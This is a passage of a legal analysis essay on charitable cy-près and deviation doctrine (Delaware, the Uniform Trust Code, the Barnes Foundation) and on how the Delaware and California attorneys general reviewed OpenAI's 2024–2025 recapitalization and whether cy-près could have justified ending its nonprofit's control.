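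Finally, the substitute no longer has to be the closest one available. Under section 413 of the code it must be "consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes", and under section 67 of the Restatement it must reasonably approximate the old purpose. If several purposes are reasonably close, the Restatement's comment favours the more useful one. Not every state has adopted this standard. Montana enacted the code's grounds and standard in its *Cy pres* section (2023), while West Virginia's *Cy pres* section accepts waste as a ground but still requires the court to follow the donor's intention "as nearly as possible".

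### Delaware's statute

Delaware has instead narrowed the grounds on which a court may act. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 248*, which created section 3541 in 1979, covered purposes that had become "indefinite or impossible or impractical of fulfillment". The present version, in the Delaware Code's *Chapter 35. Trusts*, requires either that the purpose be unlawful under the state or federal constitution or that the trust "no longer serve any charitable or noncharitable purpose". If either ground exists, the Court of Chancery must change or end the trust, whether the donor's intent was general or specific. Contrary instructions in the trust document prevail.

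| | Classic test | Restatement § 67 | Uniform Trust Code § 413 | Delaware § 3541 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Impossible, impracticable or illegal | The same, plus waste | The same, plus waste | Unconstitutional, or no longer serving any purpose |
| General charitable intent | Applicant must prove it | Presumed | Presumed | Not required |
| New purpose | As near as possible | A reasonable approximation | Consistent with the donor's purposes | Consistent with the donor's purposes |

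Delaware had left out waste and excessive funding as grounds for changing a trust, as the court explained in *In re Latimer Trust* (2013). Mary Latimer had put $5,000 in trust in 1924 to maintain two burial lots in a Wilmington cemetery. By 2013 the trust held about $500,000, and in ten years the trustee had paid for maintenance once, at a cost of $13,070.50. The cemetery, which was running a deficit, asked for about $15,000 a year towards the upkeep of all 22,000 graves. Vice Chancellor Laster refused because a trust for two private graves was not charitable, so common-law cy-près could not apply, and the statute did not cover burial trusts. He added that the cemetery would have lost even if the statute had applied, because it did not make waste or excessive funding a ground for changing a trust.

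That last point was not necessary to the decision, but it follows closely from the statute's wording. Laster also thought it unclear how far the older common-law doctrine survived alongside the statute. The legislature has since barred any change to a trust's purpose except under section 3541 and one other section, "notwithstanding" any other law, so courts probably can no longer rely on the common-law doctrine.

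Under Delaware's rule, the San Francisco Foundation would have lost more quickly than it did in California, because the Buck Trust obviously still served a purpose. But Baconsfield might well have survived as an integrated park, because its purpose had become unconstitutional and the judges would have had no reason to ask whether Bacon's intent was general. His heirs could still have argued that the will's ban on any other use was a contrary instruction.

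### Deviation and the Barnes Foundation

If a charity's purpose is still sound but the donor's instructions for carrying it out have become an obstacle, a court can use its power of deviation to change those instructions without changing the purpose. Under the 1959 Restatement, it may do so if following a term is impossible or illegal, or if, because of circumstances the donor did not know of or anticipate, following it would "defeat or substantially impair" the trust's purposes. Deviation is often easier to obtain than cy-près because the applicant does not have to prove a general charitable intent. Lopez notes that courts have had trouble distinguishing the two.

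The best-known modern example is the Barnes Foundation, which Albert Barnes set up in 1922 in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, as a school for art appreciation. Its collection, which includes works by Renoir, Cézanne and Matisse, is worth billions of dollars. The founding document required the paintings to stay exactly where they hung when Barnes and his wife died, and barred the foundation from lending or selling them.

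By 2002 the foundation was running out of money. It asked a Pennsylvania court to let it enlarge its board and move the gallery to the centre of Philadelphia, and three large charities offered to help it raise $150 million if it did. Judge Stanley Ott treated the location as a means of achieving Barnes's purpose rather than part of it. He required the foundation to show that the move was the least drastic change that would keep the institution going. He heard evidence about alternatives, including selling a farmhouse and art that did not hang in the gallery, and found that they would not raise enough. He approved the move in December 2004. The new gallery opened in 2012 and reproduces the old rooms and Barnes's arrangement of the pictures.

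Opponents could reasonably say that this was a change of purpose under another name. Barnes disliked Philadelphia's art establishment and deliberately built his institution apart from it. If seeing the pictures in that setting was the point of the gift, the foundation should have had to meet the stricter test for cy-près. The outcome depended largely on how Ott classified the change, and neither the Restatement nor the case law gives a precise way to decide between the categories.

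### Restricted funds held by institutions

Universities, hospitals and other charities hold many restricted gifts in their own names, outside any separate trust. The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (2006), which every state except Pennsylvania has adopted in some form, covers money that such institutions hold for their charitable purposes. It does not cover property they use directly in their work, such as a hospital building. Section 6 gives an institution four ways to change a restriction:

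- The donor can agree in writing to release it, although the money must still go to a charitable purpose of the institution.
- A court can change a restriction on how the institution manages or invests the fund, under a rule much like deviation.
- A court can change the fund's purpose if it has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. This is cy-près in the form the Uniform Trust Code gave it.
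- The institution can make the change itself, without a court, if the fund is worth less than $25,000 and is more than twenty years old. It must notify the attorney general and wait 60 days, one of the grounds for cy-près must exist, and the new use must be consistent with the purposes in the gift document. Some states have set a higher limit.

The last of these is a practical concession. A lawyer's fees for a cy-près petition could easily consume a $20,000 scholarship fund.

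### Avoiding waste or honouring the donor

Scholars have complained for generations about the "dead hand", the control donors keep over property after they die. Circumstances change in ways no donor can foresee, and the public supports the charity by exempting it from tax. In *Beyond Donor Intent*, Magallanes proposes using cy-près more widely to relieve charities of gifts that have become burdens. *Restricted Charitable Gifts*, an article in the *Albany Law Review*, considers whether the public should have a say when its views of social good differ from those of the donor and the charity.

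Lopez thinks the reforms have already gone too far. The comments to the uniform acts rely on claims about what most donors would want, which he calls speculative. He also doubts that donors can protect themselves by careful drafting. In a 2002 Maryland case, a donor had left money to a Baltimore charity for a building for white patients who needed rehabilitation. If the gift was "not acceptable", the money was to go to a university hospital. The court struck out the racial restriction and let the Baltimore charity keep the money, reasoning that naming a second charity showed a general charitable intent. Lopez objects that the donor had said where the money should go in that event, and he would have courts presume a specific intent instead. He is less convincing when he suggests that the code's "consistent" standard could justify the outcome in *Da Costa*. Both uses were educational, but few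 judges would accept Christian instruction as consistent with a gift for the study of Judaism.

The disagreement depends partly on what counts as waste. Half a million dollars for two graves is waste because it is far more than the graves need. The Buck Trust's money could be put to good use in Marin, though it could have achieved more in Oakland. If that were enough to justify a change, a court could redirect nearly every charitable fund in the country, because someone can nearly always name a needier recipient. Donors would then have little reason to attach terms to their gifts, and some might not give. The case for loosening the doctrine is much stronger when a court redirects only a surplus, because the donor's project then loses nothing.

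### Who may apply, and why the attorney general takes part

The trustee usually brings the petition, because it has to carry out the trust's terms. At common law the attorney general could also apply, but the donor generally could not. The Uniform Trust Code gives the donor that right, and North Carolina's *Cy pres* section extends it to beneficiaries and "any other interested party". Heirs more often oppose the petition, since they may inherit if the trust fails.

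None of these people necessarily speaks for those the charity is meant to help, so courts insist on hearing the attorney general, as a Delaware court did in *New Castle Common*. When *Jackson v. Phillips* was first argued in March 1863, only the trustees and the family were represented, and the judges then ordered the attorney general to join the suit. He could oppose a change or propose his own scheme, but only the court could approve one.

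Attorneys general have argued both for and against changing a donor's terms. Georgia's attorney general argued for changing the trust to save Baconsfield. Delaware's opposed a medical centre's petition to spend a donor's money in a way he had not provided for (*In re Estate of du Pont*, Court of Chancery, 1994). Pennsylvania's supported the Barnes Foundation's plan before the hearings had begun, and Judge Ott severely criticised the office for it in January 2004. Ott wrote that only the attorney general had the authority to demand information about other options, and that by cheering on the foundation's witnesses the office had kept the court from seeing a balanced case.

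## How did Delaware and California review OpenAI's restructuring?

OpenAI never asked a court to approve its restructuring, unlike the Barnes Foundation, which had to persuade a judge before it could move its paintings. The attorneys general of Delaware and California therefore had to examine the plan themselves, largely in private, and decide whether to sue. Over about a year, OpenAI gave up its first plan and negotiated the recapitalization that replaced it.

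### Why two states had authority

Jennings had authority because OpenAI had incorporated in Delaware. Bonta relied on California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (Government Code section 12580 et seq.), which covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold property in California. OpenAI has always had its headquarters there and registered to do business in the state in January 2016, a month after its incorporation.

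The Act allowed Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI was carrying out the purposes in its certificate. Under section 12588 he could question people under oath and demand their records, and section 12591 preserved his office's older common-law powers. In an early letter, Public Citizen reminded his office that California's Corporations Code also lets an attorney general ask a court to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. This threat was probably weaker than it sounds, because a California court would be unlikely to dissolve a Delaware corporation.

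It was less clear which state's law a court would apply. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs how a corporation runs itself, unless another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. The San Francisco Foundation coalition's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accepted that Delaware law governed matters such as OpenAI's bylaws and board meetings. But it used that exception to argue that California law governed the charitable trust over OpenAI's assets, because OpenAI had built up those assets while based in California. The choice of law could matter a great deal, because under California law the trust theory would cover OpenAI's general funds.

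OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) mentions the extent of Bonta's authority only in a footnote, along with the argument OpenAI could have made that a corporation's structure is an internal matter. Its lawyers wrote that these arguments were "not profitably addressed" while OpenAI was cooperating with both offices. This was sensible, since they would have gained little by disputing Bonta's authority while asking him not to act.

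The memorandum OpenAI signed with California in October 2025 largely settled whether the state had authority over it, but not which state's law applied. The opening paragraphs describe the Act as covering out-of-state charities "such as the NFP" (the OpenAI nonprofit). OpenAI and the California Department of Justice also agreed to take any dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, even though Delaware law defines the duties of OpenAI's directors.

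### The first plan

Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI planned to move control of its core business from the nonprofit to a PBC. OpenAI (2024) published its own account on 27 December. Its main reason for the change was that it needed to raise more money. In 2019 the company had estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI. By the end of 2024 its competitors were investing hundreds of billions, and OpenAI wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

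OpenAI also objected that the nonprofit's board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission", which a PBC's directors must do. It added that the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the business. Under the plan, the nonprofit would hire its own leadership and staff, and independent financial advisers would value its PBC shares.

Not for Private Gain replied in its open letter that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the mission. The coalition also pointed out that OpenAI had not explained why removing the profit caps, which investors disliked, required ending the nonprofit's control. The coalition seems to have been right, because the recapitalization removed the caps and kept the nonprofit in control.

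### The offices begin asking questions

Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its plan. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) quotes a letter she sent to the company's lawyers that month, in which she referred to reports of a conversion and asked to review the terms of any transaction "prior to its consummation". She wrote that OpenAI's beneficiaries had an interest in ensuring that charitable assets did not pass to private interests "without due consideration". Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, replied in a public statement that the nonprofit would continue to exist and would receive full value for its stake.

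Her intervention was somewhat unexpected, since Delaware has a reputation for leaving both businesses and charities alone. California's charity regulators have a tougher reputation. Public Citizen had been urging both states' attorneys general to investigate since November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired and then rehired Sam Altman as chief executive. It argued that OpenAI's nonprofit no longer operated as a nonprofit, and it wanted any for-profit company that took control to pay a premium to a separate charity. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, put that premium at $30 billion or more.

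Bonta's review is harder to date. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he described a year-and-a-half investigation, which would have begun around April 2024, about five months before the first reports of the plan. He may have been counting earlier inquiries into the nonprofit or rounding up.

Bonta's office was investigating OpenAI by 6 December 2024, when a deputy attorney general, Christopher Lamerdin, wrote to the company. Lamerdin cited the clause in its certificate that irrevocably dedicates its assets to its charitable purpose. According to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, he asked how OpenAI planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, what those assets were worth and what the restructuring would involve. He wanted answers by 8 January.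 When reporters asked whether OpenAI had met the deadline, the office declined to comment on a continuing investigation.

OpenAI's competitors also pressed the attorneys general. Meta wrote to Bonta on 12 December, warning of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" if startups could have a charity's tax advantages until they were ready to make money. Elon Musk, who by then ran the AI company xAI, had asked a federal court in California to block the conversion. He also asked both attorneys general to make OpenAI auction the nonprofit's stake, NZ Herald reported.

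On 30 December Jennings filed a brief in Musk's case as a friend of the court, a non-party who offers the judge information or arguments. She disclosed that she was investigating the restructuring (Law360, *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*, 2025). Musk and his fellow plaintiffs welcomed the investigation but argued that Delaware had already "dropped the regulatory ball" and could not protect their interests (Law360, *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late*, 2025).

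Musk had a point about the delay, because neither office had publicly challenged OpenAI's 2019 transfer of staff and technology to its for-profit subsidiary. The San Francisco Foundation's coalition believed that OpenAI should have reported the transfer to California's attorney general. OpenAI's lawyers replied that it had done so, but the filing they cited dates from November 2020, more than a year and a half after the company announced the subsidiary.

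### What the offices could threaten

OpenAI did not need a licence from either attorney general to restructure. If its nonprofit's board approved the plan, OpenAI could have gone ahead, and an attorney general who objected would have had to sue. California has a statute on the sale of nonprofit health facilities, which its officials used in the 1990s, but OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that it did not apply to OpenAI.

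The possibility of a lawsuit gave the offices considerable power because OpenAI was short of time. It had closed a $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024, and Axios reported that it had promised investors they could have their money back if it did not convert within two years. In a later court filing, quoted in Not for Private Gain, OpenAI described terms that let investors withdraw from funding commitments or reclaim their money with interest if the company did not simplify its capital structure. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in May 2025 that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds, and that those who joined had made their money conditional on "near-term structure changes".

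Because of these conditions, a state's lawsuit could do great damage even if the state eventually lost. A case about the duties of a charity's directors can easily take two years with appeals, and any new investor would have to consider the risk of a judge undoing the transaction.

The attorneys general also had reasons to avoid a trial. No court had ever applied Delaware's deferential standard from *Oberly* to a company like OpenAI. If Jennings had lost, she would have won no concessions and set a precedent against herself. In a settlement, she could also obtain detailed safety commitments that a judge might never have ordered.

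### The campaign of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the San Francisco Foundation's coalition filed its petition with Bonta. The Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025) lists among its members the California Endowment, the Omidyar Network and several large unions. The coalition asked him to sue, halt the restructuring until he had established the full value of the nonprofit's assets, and have OpenAI transfer that value to independent charities. Its members put that value at up to $300 billion, the reported valuation of the whole company. Such a petition is a formal step that requires the attorney general to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

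The coalition's model was California's requirement in the 1990s that health insurers and other health providers endow new foundations when they became for-profit companies. One coalition member, the California Wellness Foundation, was created through such a conversion. Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that the coalition was "not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit". It wanted a proper accounting of the assets and an independent charity to hold them.

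Not for Private Gain, by contrast, urged both attorneys general to stop the plan altogether, arguing in an open letter that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. The letter was dated 17 April and published on 23 April. Goldman (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that it had more than 30 signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz also signed.

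They also gave the two offices thirteen questions to put to OpenAI. These included whether the board had formally approved investments that depended on the restructuring, whether any director would receive equity in the new company, and what had changed since May 2023, when Altman told Congress that the existing structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission. They wanted the offices not only to stop the plan but also to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and to make sure the board had the staff and budget to oversee a company with thousands of employees.

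Between the petition and the open letter, Bonta's office declined Musk's request to join his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the office told Musk he had not shown that joining would benefit the public and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. In February, an investor group led by Musk had offered about $97 billion for control of OpenAI. By refusing, Bonta avoided the appearance of helping a competitor, but he still had to decide how to respond to the restructuring.

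Meanwhile, OpenAI was looking for allies in California. On 15 April it named a commission to advise on its charitable work. The members included the farm workers' leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former chief executive of the California Endowment, which had signed the petition against OpenAI six days earlier.

### Why OpenAI reversed itself in May

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all and own a large share of the new PBC. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic and xAI were also PBCs, but that only OpenAI's would be under a nonprofit's board.

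OpenAI partly credited the attorneys general for its decision. In OpenAI (2025), Taylor wrote that the decision followed "hearing from civic leaders and engaging in constructive dialogue" with the two offices, and Altman gave employees nearly the same explanation. The Delaware Department of Justice later went further, attributing the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. But none of these accounts describes what the officials told OpenAI or whether either threatened to sue. OpenAI also had a reason to flatter two offices that could still block its plans, and Jennings was describing her own success.

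In October 2025 Jennings listed three aims that she said she had pursued from the beginning: putting the safety mission ahead of profit, keeping the nonprofit in control, and treating it fairly in the transaction. The earlier letters give a slightly different impression, because the published parts of her first letter are about charitable assets passing into private hands, and Lamerdin's questions were about transfers and values. The open letter made control the central issue less than two weeks before the reversal. Jennings may well have raised control in private much earlier, but it is also possible that the outside critics persuaded both offices to insist on it.

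Musk's $97.4 billion bid may have mattered too. As long as OpenAI planned to take control away from the nonprofit, it had to explain what that control was worth, and the bid made a lower valuation hard to defend. Keeping the nonprofit in control let OpenAI's lawyers argue that the bid "would have no relevance", as they told Bonta ten days after OpenAI announced the change.

The attorneys general were probably decisive. In March a federal judge had denied Musk's request to block the conversion, though she offered him an early trial. The petitioners and the signatories of the open letter could only ask others to act. Until Musk's case came to trial, the two attorneys general were best placed to stop the plan, and OpenAI's investors were unlikely to wait for them indefinitely. The critics seem to have made it harder for either official to settle for money alone.

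OpenAI kept some of what it had wanted. Altman described the new arrangement as "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", which is roughly what investors had asked for. Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that the announcement "might be a step in the right direction" but that OpenAI had published too few details for anyone to judge.

OpenAI relied on the new position in its formal reply to the petition, dated 15 May. Its lawyers told Bonta that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work. That was accurate when they wrote it, but the coalition had been describing the plan OpenAI published in December. The lawyers added that the nonprofit could remove PBC directors at any time and would have to consent to any change in the mission or sale of the company. They concluded that there was no longer a conversion for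 Bonta to stop, and no reason to hand the assets to other charities.

### From the reversal to the approvals

The two offices spent the next five months examining the revised plan. Jennings had hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. Without Moelis, she would have had to rely heavily on figures from OpenAI's own advisers about the size of the nonprofit's stake. Bonta also had advisers, but the memorandum does not name them.

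In September the officials widened the discussion to ChatGPT's safety. Forty-four attorneys general had already written to AI companies about harm to children when Jennings and Bonta met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware. On 5 September the two sent OpenAI a joint letter expressing "serious concerns", particularly about children and teenagers, as WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reported. They cited news reports linking chatbot conversations to recent suicides. SHOOTonline quoted them as writing that the "recent deaths are unacceptable". They added that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this.

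Any attorney general can use consumer protection law against a dangerous product. Jennings and Bonta also claimed that an unsafe chatbot could breach OpenAI's duty as a charity. They made this claim before deciding on OpenAI's recapitalization, and reminded the board that the recapitalization "is subject to review" (quoted in Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025, *Too Much Chatter?*).

Six days later, OpenAI's *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) added that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion and that the PBC's charter would require the mission to guide safety decisions. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen still urged both officials to reject the plan, arguing that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

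OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed the memorandum on 27 October, 17 days after the first notice, which suggests that the two sides had already agreed on most of the terms. Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day, in return for commitments on nonprofit control and safety. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission, and credited most of the improvements to the attorneys general. This assessment is better evidence of the two offices' influence than anything OpenAI said in May, because the coalition had no deal to protect and the concessions appear in documents the offices negotiated.

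Bonta's list of concessions also included OpenAI's promise to stay in California. A state official would understandably want this, but it has little obvious connection to a mission to benefit all of humanity.

Newspapers reported that the officials had approved the deal. Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) also noted that the decision followed a heavy lobbying campaign. But Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. Under the memorandum, his decision not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out no material facts, and he expressly reserved all his rights.

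For investors, this was close enough to approval. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure* reports that Altman said on a call the day the recapitalization took effect that the "most likely path" for the new company was to sell shares on the stock market. That would have been very hard while either state might still sue to stop the restructuring.

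## Could cy-près have justified ending the nonprofit's control?

OpenAI's first plan would probably have failed the test for cy-près in either state. The plan would have turned the nonprofit into a wealthy shareholder that made grants while a PBC ran the laboratory. To approve this as a change of purpose, a court would have had to find that the old purpose had failed and that grant-making was close enough to replace it. A better argument for OpenAI was that its purpose had not changed and it needed nobody's permission.

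Much of the legal analysis comes from Ellen Aprill of Loyola Law School in Los Angeles and Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz of UCLA, all scholars of nonprofit law. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), they wrote that Delaware's cases treat a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes. If so, OpenAI's board could not simply have put the nonprofit's assets to a different use, although Delaware's corporate theory may give boards more freedom.

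### Impossible or only expensive

Chan Loui and Horwitz reviewed the grounds for cy-près in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). OpenAI's purpose had not become illegal or impossible, and it was not wasteful, since OpenAI was complaining that it had too little money. The remaining ground was impracticability, which they call ill-defined and rarely applied. Delaware's statute does not list that ground, so a petition under it would have failed without a court having to consider impracticability.

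OpenAI's case for impracticability would have rested on the cost of computing power. Replying to the San Francisco Foundation's petition, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. The lawyers also quoted the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, under which OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. They argued that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI could end up with a few companies that had no charitable mission.

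A judge could have accepted nearly all of this and still refused the petition, because OpenAI also had to show that it could not raise the money while the nonprofit stayed in control. Investors seem to have objected mainly to the profit caps, and even those may not have mattered much. Obsolete, a newsletter about the politics of AI, quotes the economist Luigi Zingales as saying that a cap of 100 times the money invested "does not really constrain" fundraising. OpenAI had also agreed to some of the deadlines. Chan Loui notes that it might have had to return $20 billion of the $40 billion it raised in April 2025 if it did not restructure by the end of the year. A trustee who agrees to such terms is in a weak position to cite them as the obstacle to keeping control.

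Later events also count against OpenAI. SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment under the recapitalization, which left the nonprofit in control. But investors may have accepted this because the control was weaker. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, pointed out that a nonprofit that only appoints a PBC's directors cannot be sure they will put the mission first, because Delaware law lets them choose profit over purpose. They wrote before the attorneys general obtained their safety conditions.

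The critics' more basic objection was that OpenAI's purpose did not require it to build AGI first. Not for Private Gain quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, saying in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". A laboratory that worked more slowly could still try to make AGI go well. OpenAI could have argued that humanity would be better off if it built AGI before its rivals did. The coalition disputed this, saying that OpenAI had reportedly cut back its safety testing and had broken a promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to its AGI safety team. It added that OpenAI's main advantage over its competitors was the nonprofit's duty to humanity, and that the plan would have freed the laboratory from that duty. This last point is the most useful to a court, since a judge would hesitate to rank AI companies by safety.

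OpenAI would have had little trouble showing a general charitable intent, because the dissolution clause in its certificate of incorporation suggests that nobody meant the property to return to the donors.

### Was control a purpose or a means?

OpenAI's position, as Chan Loui understood it, was that the plan changed the nonprofit's activities but not its purpose. The certificate gives this some support. The 2015 version refers to providing "funding for research". Under the 2020 version, the nonprofit will pursue its purpose "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research", and it may also support "related educational, economic, and safety policy research and initiatives". Neither version mentions control of a company, even though the board rewrote the clause a year after creating the for-profit subsidiary. On this reading, control was one of several ways to pursue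 the purpose, and the board could give up the control it had chosen in 2019.

A judge might have treated control as more than an ordinary business decision but less than the purpose itself, in which case the doctrine of deviation would have applied. OpenAI would have had to show that keeping control would defeat or substantially impair the purpose because of circumstances its founders had not anticipated. Altman said in 2022 that they had not expected massive scale to matter as much as it did, which would have helped OpenAI. But they had clearly anticipated pressure from investors. They designed the 2019 structure to withstand it and announced their commitment to the mission "regardless of how the world evolves". A judge who followed the Barnes decision would also have looked for the least drastic change, and removing the profit caps was less drastic than removing control.

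Critics answered that control was the charity's most important asset. The nonprofit owned OpenAI GP LLC, which was general partner of the for-profit partnership and managed the subsidiary in which Microsoft had invested. This gave a charity's board the final say over a leading AI laboratory. The open letter argued that the nonprofit would also control AGI if OpenAI built it, because Microsoft had no contractual rights to that technology. The nonprofit could then have subsidised access to AGI or even handed it to a government. The attorneys general could enforce the mission against the laboratory only because the nonprofit's directors, whom they could sue, controlled it.

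The letter Not for Private Gain argued that no price could replace this control. It compared selling it to a charity, set up to make nuclear technology safe, selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes. Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who later signed the letter, told Obsolete that control of OpenAI was "uniquely well suited to the nonprofit's purpose", so even a lot of money would not be equivalent.

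Chan Loui went further, writing that the nonprofit's primary purpose was to control how OpenAI developed AI. That purpose is hard to find in the certificate. Dorff's version is easier to defend because it treats control as property. A charity may usually sell a valuable asset if the proceeds will serve its purpose as well as the asset did, so the dispute becomes about what the money could achieve.

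The critics disagreed about whether the nonprofit could justifiably give up control. The open letter accepted that money can buy influence over AGI in principle, but said that nobody could now buy as much as the nonprofit already had. In February 2025, Chan Loui and Horwitz wrote that they thought the nonprofit could give up its role as parent company if it received fair value, including payment for the loss of control; if most of its directors had no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners; and if its new work included monitoring AI companies, including OpenAI, and reporting on their conduct. Obsolete later suggested that an independent nonprofit with $150 billion might do more for the mission by lobbying for binding safeguards on every developer, since a single laboratory that slows down can be overtaken.

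The San Francisco Foundation's coalition believed that the board had already lost real control, because employees and investors had forced it to take Altman back in November 2023. This weakens the argument that no payment could make up for losing control, since a power that a board cannot use against its own staff and investors is worth less to the public than it appears on paper. But a firmer board could use the same legal power later, or an attorney general could sue directors who failed to use it. A charity that had sold control would probably never get it back.

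### Grants for health, education and science

Even if the old purpose had failed, the court would have had to approve the new one. Chan Loui and Horwitz doubted that general grants for health care, education and science would qualify, because they had little to do with ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. The monitoring work they proposed was closer to the original purpose. The Restatement's looser standard would have given OpenAI more room, though probably not enough.

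OpenAI could have improved its chances by limiting the grants to uses of AI. Its May 2025 letter describes an AI tutor developed with Khan Academy, tools for blind people, and $50 million in grants, computing and software access for a consortium with 15 research institutions. Projects like these fit fairly well with the certificate, which allows the nonprofit to support the distribution of AI's "associated benefits", but they would do much less to make AGI safe. The Foundation's first commitment after the recapitalization, $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", at least partly covers both benefits and safety.

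Much would have depended on how broadly the judge described the purpose, as it did when the Massachusetts court turned an anti-slavery fund into one for schools. Giving a hospital free AI tools would suit OpenAI's purpose if that was to spread the benefits of AI, but would be a poor substitute for control of the laboratory if the purpose was to influence how AGI is built.

### Why a negotiation took the place of a hearing

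Nobody appears to have asked a court to apply cy-près to OpenAI. The company had good reasons not to, since it would have had to concede that its purpose was changing and prove that the old one had failed. The closest any court came to judging the first plan was in Musk's suit to block it, which raised the separate question of whether his donations had created a charitable trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called that question a "toss-up", but wrote that if they had, the balance of equities would favour him in the event of a breach.

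Because the review was private, OpenAI never had to prove in public that the plan was necessary. In a hearing, lawyers could have questioned its directors under oath about which investors had refused to invest, whether they objected to the caps or to nonprofit control, and what alternatives the board had considered. The public still has no full answer to the open letter's questions about those alternatives. Nobody checked the attorneys general's work the way Judge Ott did in the Barnes case.

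But the negotiation also kept the nonprofit in control, which it would have lost if a judge had ruled that the plan changed only its activities. Negotiating was probably better for the public than taking that risk, although the next charity that wants to give up control of a laboratory will have no ruling to guide it.

### A laboratory that can no longer compete

The test might give a different result for a weaker laboratory. Suppose a nonprofit with OpenAI's purpose controls a company whose models have fallen several generations behind. They have offered investors ordinary shares, tried working more slowly and looked for another charity to merge with, but nobody will fund the company while the nonprofit controls it. This nonprofit would have the evidence of impracticability that OpenAI lacked.

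The nonprofit might still not qualify for cy-près if its advanced laboratory closed, because its purpose includes "conducting and/or funding" research and it could pay for smaller projects elsewhere. Only its method would have failed, and a court could allow a new one through deviation, if the board needed permission at all. The result would be different if the charity's purpose in its certificate were to operate a laboratory at the frontier of AI, much as Queen of Angels existed to operate a hospital. That purpose would have failed, and a court applying the classic test could replace it.

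The nearest substitute would probably be research on AI safety or testing other companies' models for dangerous abilities. The nonprofit might also sell the laboratory to a careful developer under binding conditions. The Charter says that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", but a substitute under cy-près only has to be close to the old purpose, and may well be less effective. Delaware's statute would be stricter even here, because the court would have no ground to act as long as the charity's property could still serve a charitable purpose by supporting useful safety research.

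### A goal that someone else reaches

OpenAI's founders planned for the possibility that a rival would be about to build AGI. The Charter commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to doing so before OpenAI. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The clause is meant to prevent a race late in AGI's development that leaves no time for safety precautions.

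If a rival met those conditions, OpenAI could lend it engineers, computing power and technology without asking a court for cy-près. OpenAI's certificate does not require it to build AGI itself, and under the Charter it would count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others build it. But the nonprofit would need control of the laboratory to do this, because a minority shareholder could not order a company to stop competing. That need is perhaps the best evidence that control was closely tied to the purpose.

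It would be difficult to make OpenAI keep this promise. The Charter is not part of the certificate, and the board would decide whether a rival was "value-aligned". Investors could also lose a lot of money if OpenAI kept the promise. The 2025 conditions help somewhat, because the Delaware Department of Justice required the PBC to use the Charter's principles and to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The promise appears in the Charter under "Long-term safety", so the directors could reasonably treat it as a safety issue and disregard the shareholders' losses.

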